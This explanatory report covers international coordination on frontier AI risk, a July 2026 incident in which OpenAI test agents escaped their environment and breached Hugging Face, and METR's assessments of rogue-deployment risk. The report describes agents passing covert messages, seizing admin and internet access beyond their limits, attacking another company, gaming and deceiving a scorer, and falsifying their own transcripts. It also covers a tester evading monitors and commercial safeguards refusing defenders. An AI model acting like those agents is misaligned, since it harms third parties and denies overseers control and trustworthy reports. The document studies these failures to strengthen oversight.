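# International coordination on frontier AI risk: developers, governments and outside testers

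## Why frontier AI risk takes more than one actor to manage

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies train them, mostly in the United States and China, and people almost everywhere use them. Three kinds of actor are responsible for managing their risks. Developers, the companies that train the models, decide how to build them and when to release them. Governments make laws and can punish those who break them. Outside testers are nonprofit, academic or commercial bodies, independent of the developer, that examine the models and the companies' practices. None of the three can manage these risks alone, but people disagree more about whether a single country can.

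Researchers and officials worry most about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as breaking into computer systems or turning a pathogen into a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Evidence on misuse was already growing by the end of 2025. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control. But they stopped collecting evidence before December 2025, and reports of runaway AI agents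 in 2026, including the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, make that judgement harder to rely on.

Both dangers can cross borders. A group in one country can rent a model from a company in a second, run it in a data centre in a third and attack hospitals in a fourth. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the company cannot recall it or cut off the group's access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can reach AI products from abroad, and accidents and misuse spill over borders.

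### What each actor has and lacks

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, including what data went into it, what went wrong during training and how it did on internal evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The leading developers also run models in-house that are more capable than any they sell. A developer can also retrain a model, limit who uses it or take it off the market. Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

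A developer has no authority over its rivals and, nearly as important, others have no reason to take its word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the poor record of companies in other industries that assessed themselves, and think outsiders are right to be sceptical.

A government can demand documents, fine a company or block an export, while companies cannot enforce their promises to each other in these ways. It also holds secret information about threats, including which states and groups want which weapons and how those weapons work. Government testing institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate frontier models, can combine this information with what developers know about their models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called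 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure a model's underlying abilities and not just its refusals. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the center's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

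Governments are short of money and staff by the industry's standards. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its institute in 2023, less than the major developers spend in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more funding.

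Outside testers offer independence and often expertise that a ministry cannot hire. What they can find out depends on their access, which can range from the public product to internal models, records and staff. Most assessments today rest on public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues observe that when a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are released. They propose something closer to a financial audit, which would check a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard and so be broader than a test of one model. To protect auditors' independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that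 staff wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditor and developer. Even with these protections, an auditor who finds something alarming can only report it and must rely on others to act.

### Why too little gets spent on safety

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The measure prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, five times its cost, so the world as a whole should buy it. But a developer that would bear 10% of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, expects to save only $1 billion, so it reasonably declines. A country that would bear 15% of the loss expects to save $1.5 billion and declines for the same reason. With these figures, anyone who would bear less than 20% of the loss does better not to buy the measure, and if the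 harm spreads widely enough, there may be nobody who would bear that much.

In principle, the developer and the country can solve this by splitting the $2 billion cost. If their shares of the loss do not overlap, together they bear 25% of it and stand to gain $2.5 billion. The developer could pay $0.8 billion and the country $1.2 billion, and both would come out ahead. But if a second country bears another 15% of the loss, any two of the three can cover the cost, and the third benefits without paying. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other two.

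A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and scientists who met in Venice in 2024 classed AI safety as one, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. But Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, narrow a release or pay for emergency capacity that may sit idle. A developer that delays a model for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Much of the cost of safety research comes up front, while competitors who paid nothing also benefit from the results, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

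Nobody knows how large the shortfall is, but there are estimates of what would be worth spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid other risks of death. By that measure, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

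### What the parties keep to themselves

In the example, everyone knows that the measure cuts the risk by one percentage point. In practice, the developer has the best estimate of the cut, and even that may be rough. The bargain between the developer and the first country is worthwhile for them only if the cut is more than 0.8 of a point, and below 0.2 of a point the measure is not worth its cost to the world as a whole. But the developer has a stake in what the country believes. It has reason to overstate the cut if it hopes for a subsidy, and to understate it if it faces a costly mandate. An independent tester who can establish the size of the cut may therefore make a deal possible without contributing any money.

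Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Developers protect intellectual property, and a published list of a model's weak points would help attackers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe strong commercial incentives to withhold what a system can do and strong security incentives not to disclose its vulnerabilities. But confidentiality can also hide a safety problem, or training data that the company had no right to use, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from legitimate secrecy. Brundage and colleagues do not think that public transparency can solve this problem, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. They favour showing those details to a trusted third party who then publishes conclusions.

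Governments also withhold information. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Without seeing the framework, developers abroad and allied governments can hardly align their own tests with it.

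Uncertainty can undermine cooperation even among parties who want to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund and everyone suffers if the total falls short of a threshold. When players do not know where the threshold lies or what will happen beyond it, contributions collapse, even though they understand the stakes and would all prefer to succeed. Each player expects the others to hold back and so holds back too. AI developers and governments are in a similar position because they disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see what the others would do in an emergency. However, the experiments leave out the power of real governments to make others contribute.

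### Four tasks that coordination can mean

People who call for coordination may have any of four tasks in mind, and the tasks ask very different things of the parties.

Common standards are shared rules about which capabilities count as dangerous and what must follow when a model has them. Developers currently use the same terms to mean different things. In the safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "High" rating commits OpenAI to security controls and safeguards, Microsoft to further review and mitigation, and Meta to not releasing the model. An official who hears that a model is "high risk" therefore learns little without knowing whose scale it is. Agreement will probably come slowly, because the science is not settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build on, and most existing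 standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and address narrower systems.

Shared information includes evaluation results, warnings about attackers, and incident reports, which are notices to an authority, another company or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. It can also include emergency plans. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file in advance what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger that response, so that they know one another's plans before an emergency begins. Sharing of this kind needs little legal authority, but each party has to trust the others with the information it provides.

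In shared testing, several parties evaluate the same model, or run the same methods and compare results. The developer supplies the model, the government contributes classified knowledge, and the outside tester has a reputation that does not depend on what the tests find. Government institutes work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

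Enforcement means penalizing those who break a rule, with a fine, a lost contract, or a ban on sales or on buying advanced chips. Insurers and large customers can do a little of this by refusing business, but most of it falls to governments. Enforcement between countries also requires verification, meaning methods that give one party good reason to believe that another is keeping an agreement. A 2023 survey by Ho and colleagues found early work on international standards and very little oversight or certification. The hard measures already in place were export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China.

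Groups of countries often have standards without enforcing them. Enforcing standards without information or testing is guesswork, because nobody can tell who has broken the rules.

### The case for domestic law and competition

Sceptics of international coordination have some good arguments. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can take years when countries want different things, all of which Bengio and colleagues list as real costs. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by international agreement when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China, they add, cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential model parameters and training processes. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer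 and colleagues (2025) consider a central world body premature. They prefer many overlapping efforts, which may duplicate one another but also serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail.

Domestic law can even solve the problem in the invented example. If a statute made the developer liable for the country's losses as well as its own, the developer would bear 25% of the loss and would buy the measure without any treaty. Compulsory insurance might have a similar effect. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, if the AI companies jointly owned the insurer, a mandate to insure would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Competition can help too, since a company whose model harms its customers will lose them to a safer rival.

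Each of these remedies works only under certain conditions. Liability works in the example because 10% and 15% add up to more than 20%; if the country had borne 8%, the developer would still decline. A court must also be able to trace the harm to a choice the developer made, which is often difficult with AI, and no company can pay damages beyond what it owns. A statute could order the measure, but only where the government can enforce it against the developer, and most countries do not host a frontier developer. They can ban a foreign model from their market, but that does nothing about a pathogen that someone made with it elsewhere. Competition rewards the qualities that buyers can see, but they cannot easily see how well a company guards against a biological attack, and most of the victims would not be its customers.

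Kerry and colleagues oppose centralisation, but even they accept that domestic governance alone is not enough. Rivals can also cooperate in some areas without giving up an advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but still work together on safety information and standards. It names risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods as areas where AI companies and countries could do the same. The sceptics' objections apply most to enforcement by an international body, and much less to shared information and testing, which require countries to give up little sovereignty and leave each free to write its own law. They may well be right about enforcement for now. Wilkinson and colleagues, who want binding rules, doubt that governments will agree to any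 until a crisis makes inaction too harmful, as happened when the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked.

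## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The models took credentials, internal data and four private code repositories, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. For nine days after the break-in began, nobody knew the models were OpenAI's.

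Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. A company's account of its own accident calls for some suspicion, but much of this one is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes those parts more credible.

### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The models were running as agents, working through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had not meant them to communicate this way. By May 26 some had also found a way onto the internet, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. OpenAI does not say in its report what the team did about it.

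On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They do not seem to have noticed that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before. OpenAI discovered this on July 5, after the agents had overloaded the server and brought it down.

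OpenAI took the server offline the same day and withdrew the agents' credentials. On July 6 it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The repairs fixed the flaw but did not address the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although other staff had seen the board in May and again on June 27. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face.

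### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI models that sift its security logs, and shut the agents out on July 13. Three days later, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The main model behind the attack was a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff could use, but Hugging Face did not know this yet. It considered either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none. Its evidence did include the name of an OpenAI server, which came up when the two companies compared findings on July 20.

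When Hugging Face staff gave the attack logs to commercial frontier models for help with the investigation, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Nobody had arranged an exception in advance. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. One company's model safeguards can therefore hinder another company's response to an emergency.

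On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged more suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and five and a half hours later its staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

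In a public statement the next day, July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. This was true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI had needed Hugging Face's help to understand it. The statement did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July.

OpenAI corrected and added to its first statement within about a week. On July 28 it explained that the "pre-release model" in that statement was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. On July 29 it named the outside organisations helping with the review. OpenAI took longer to disclose the earlier warnings. At Black Hat on August 5, it described the May activity and the July 4 outage. The technical report of August 26 includes the June 27 alert, which is missing from Willison's timeline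 of the Black Hat talk.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how both companies' accounts changed. Dubach does not fault them for dated corrections, but would fault them for changing a claim silently. OpenAI did not do that. But the July statements left out the warnings. Omissions are harder to catch than errors, and readers of those statements had no way to tell that anything was missing.

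### Where the time went

Some of these delays happened because a company had not detected a problem, and others because it had not told anyone about it. On June 27 OpenAI had detected the problem but let it continue, which was a third kind of failure.

| Period | Situation | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 to July 5 | Agents have administrator rights on an internal server without OpenAI's knowledge | 9 days | Not detecting |
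| June 27 to July 5 | OpenAI staff know that agents are misusing the server and let the test run | 8 days | Not acting |
| July 11 to July 20 | OpenAI does not know that its models have broken into Hugging Face | 9 days | Not detecting |
| July 13 to July 16 | Hugging Face knows of the intrusion and the public does not | 3 days | Not telling |
| July 20 to July 21 | OpenAI knows that its models were responsible and the public does not | 1 day | Not telling |
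| June 27 to August 26 | OpenAI has not published its decision to let the test run after an alert | 60 days | Not telling |

The two short delays seem reasonable. Hugging Face spent three days working out what had happened, and OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection.

Detection failed during the nine days before that, a problem OpenAI thinks it has largely fixed. It now runs a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning as they produce it, and estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But staff also have to act on an alert, and on June 27, two weeks before the breach, they had one and carried on. A new rule addresses that mistake more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.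 The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Telling outsiders sooner would probably have helped, at least a little. If Hugging Face had known in early July that agents at OpenAI had been getting onto the internet, OpenAI would have been the obvious company to call on July 13. OpenAI did tell JFrog about the software flaw within a day, because the security industry has a settled custom of reporting flaws to whoever can repair them, but there was no such custom for reporting that a model had tried to get out of its test environment. Within OpenAI, the people who ran incident response had not heard about the message board either, and they approved repairs that did not address it.

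### The outside investigation

OpenAI brought in three outside organisations. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to check the technical findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Two nonprofits investigated the models' behaviour: METR, which tests frontier models and had published an assessment of AI companies' risks in May, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented their findings on the same day that OpenAI published its technical report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR.

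The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for records, but could not search the company's systems themselves. METR took no payment, as is its policy, though the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

The investigators had planned on two days but ended up with six, and the way this happened shows what investigators can and cannot do without legal powers. By the end of the first visit, on July 31, they had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted that offer because the full set would take much longer to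 assemble, and invited them back for two more days.

During that second visit, the investigators traced a sample of the agents' messages and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the transcripts they had been given. They reported this in their August 7 draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 more transcripts, chosen by a simpler and more open search, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a final check, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that wrote them. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the message board.

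The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They could not order OpenAI to hand anything over, but they could state in their report that their evidence was incomplete, and this seems to have been enough. It worked because OpenAI cared how the report would read and was willing to help, whereas a company with more to hide might have settled for the 30%.

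### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

Many of the agents were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved, which they had not intended, and these tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the findings, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They did not rely on it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, but the agents spent days trying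 to get around the check they expected, and broke into another company as part of that effort.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and most went ahead anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated scorer, rarely people.

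OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classed fooling the scorer as the main motive of about 60%, and a search for answers or for other agents' transcripts as the main motive of about 30%. These percentages are rough, because the investigators had little time to check the model's work and the two motives often overlap. The distinction matters because a developer can protect answers by keeping them off the internet, but a model that looks for ways to deceive its grader makes every test result harder to trust, including the results that governments and outside testers rely on.

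In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It started with June 26 because agents gained administrator rights that day, and ended with July 13 because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This period leaves out the message board of May and the days up to July 19 in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, July 7 to 13, and nearly all the transcripts come from those days.

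The choice of questions probably mattered more than the choice of dates. The seven questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about the test. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the company handled the incident and what repairs it planned. The questions therefore didn't cover the decision of June 27, although it fell within the agreed dates. Knowledge of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, still depends largely on the company's own account.

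OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators stated on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a sensible way to tell readers whether the cuts matter without revealing what was cut, although readers have to trust the investigators' judgement.

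Drafts went back and forth from August 1 to August 24, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that concern that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this is to their credit, but it also gives critics good firsthand evidence of the influence over outside assessments that Brundage and colleagues had warned developers could have.

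The investigators also faced limits unrelated to OpenAI's terms. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. They saw only one transcript from before July 6. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was far too much for the investigators to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

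The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to summarize transcripts. They found that its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript and could make bad conduct look better than it was. It also left a large amount of data out of one early chart, which they did not notice for some time. They did not catch it lying deliberately, but they were not confident that they would have. They also judged, surely correctly, that the work would have been impossible in the time they had without AI. A model from a rival developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. An open-weight model like the one Hugging Face used, run on OpenAI's own machines, might at least have given the investigators a second analysis to compare.

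### What public authorities did

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by July 16, before anyone knew whom to investigate. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The draft of the bill dates from July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large developer to shut down its most powerful models, and the developer would need the technical means to comply. Developers would also have to report certain events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The incident began in such testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

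After the technical report, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on September 9, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, as writing that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the inquiry. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley sent 16 questions, asked for answers by October 1 and said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from Republicans and Democrats.

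Hawley's complaint is about OpenAI's decisions, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. A senator's letter cannot compel an answer, although a Senate committee can follow one with a subpoena. The letter also arrived 50 days after OpenAI's first disclosure and two weeks after OpenAI had voluntarily published the facts about June 27. If OpenAI had left those facts out, the senators might not have known to ask about them.

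### Inquiries with legal powers

In late July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Companies would then invite outside researchers more regularly, but the researchers would still need an invitation.

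Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the rules expressly exclude assigning blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and can subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers lend it their experts, but the board decides what to ask and what to publish. It cannot fine anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things from it.

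A board like this could have interviewed the on-call staff about June 27 and asked the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May whom it had told. It could have traced the agents' activity in OpenAI's systems up to July 19. It would not have had to worry about whether the next company would let it in. And if the rules followed Annex 13, other affected governments could have sent representatives instead of waiting for OpenAI to publish.

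One objection to adopting aviation's approach to accident investigation is that it could be too slow. METR and Redwood published 44 days after the attack ended, while Annex 13 sets a target of a year for the final report, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. Companies may also share less under compulsion. OpenAI gave more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to people it had chosen, but its lawyers might have contested every one under a subpoena. Aviation's protection from lawsuits is partly meant to address this, but it would not protect a developer's trade secrets. The location of an AI incident is also less clear than that of an air crash. These agents ran in OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions.

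These objections are better arguments for keeping voluntary investigations than for doing without investigations by a public board. Outsiders invited by the company can quickly examine how the models behaved, but the company is least likely to invite them to examine what it knew and decided. A public board can spend longer investigating those questions.

A board would also need reliable evidence. The law requires aircraft to carry flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash. Most of the transcripts in this case were missing some activity, and the agents had falsified entries in dozens of them. By July 19 agents had administrator access to the system that held their message board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them the next day. The investigators think this is unlikely to have happened but could not rule it out. If governments want air-accident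 inquiries for AI, they will first have to require developers to keep logs that the models cannot access.

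## METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR released its first Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In it, METR warned that agents inside the leading American AI companies might plausibly start running without anyone's permission. Although no law required it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test their most capable internal models and had given it non-public information, such as how their own staff use AI.

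### What METR asked and how it worked

Outside testers had usually examined one model at a time, around its public release. But developers use a new model internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), so a test at release comes too late to prevent some of the harm the model could do. METR planned to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry, according to its *november 2025 progress report* (2025).

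The Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. METR focused on what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents might, for example, use some of the company's computing power for their own purposes. METR split the question into means, motive and opportunity.

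For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged the agents' means partly by running models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. To judge motive, it collected incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its bounds and how hard it had tried to hide this.

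Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. All four companies answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model and trying to evade the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR did not do this at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so what it knew about their monitoring came largely from the companies themselves.

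METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to METR's announcement (reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*), but METR did not need their approval to publish. METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell how much evidence supports a statement. Its later reports on OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter and state whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

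### What METR found

METR concluded that agents plausibly had what they needed to start a small rogue deployment, and the podcaster Wiblin notes that this was true at all four companies. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

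In assessing means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, the skills a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

The evidence on motive is less clear. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios. The July incident suggests that the goal of passing a test can be a sufficient motive.

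METR's researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but the researcher could plan in private, which the models could not do. The most advanced models needed to reason in written language to solve hard problems. Anthropic would have caught the attack almost immediately if it could have monitored the researcher's notes as it could the models' reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This conclusion rests partly on the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

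The assessment also assumes that somebody investigates. OpenAI's staff had started the July agents, so these were not quite a rogue deployment. But METR had asked whether agents could survive a serious effort to stop them, and OpenAI was not yet making such an effort in early July.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

A tester with access only to the public product can show that a model can do something dangerous, but can rarely show that it can't. If the model fails a test, a better prompt might have worked, or the safeguards may be blocking an ability the model has. The tester also learns nothing about the more capable models the company keeps in-house.

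Access to internal models, with safeguards reduced and the written reasoning visible, removes much of this doubt. Access to versions of a model from different stages of training helps further. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. A model may later learn to leave such remarks out, and a tester who saw only the finished version would miss them.

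Internal records let a tester check what a company says about itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR had read the private version and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little basis for that second judgement.

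A tester who sees only documents depends on whoever wrote and chose them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

Interviews with staff help testers learn whether people follow the written procedures and whether they know of undocumented problems. Testers can also ask follow-up questions. However, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that testers cannot see.

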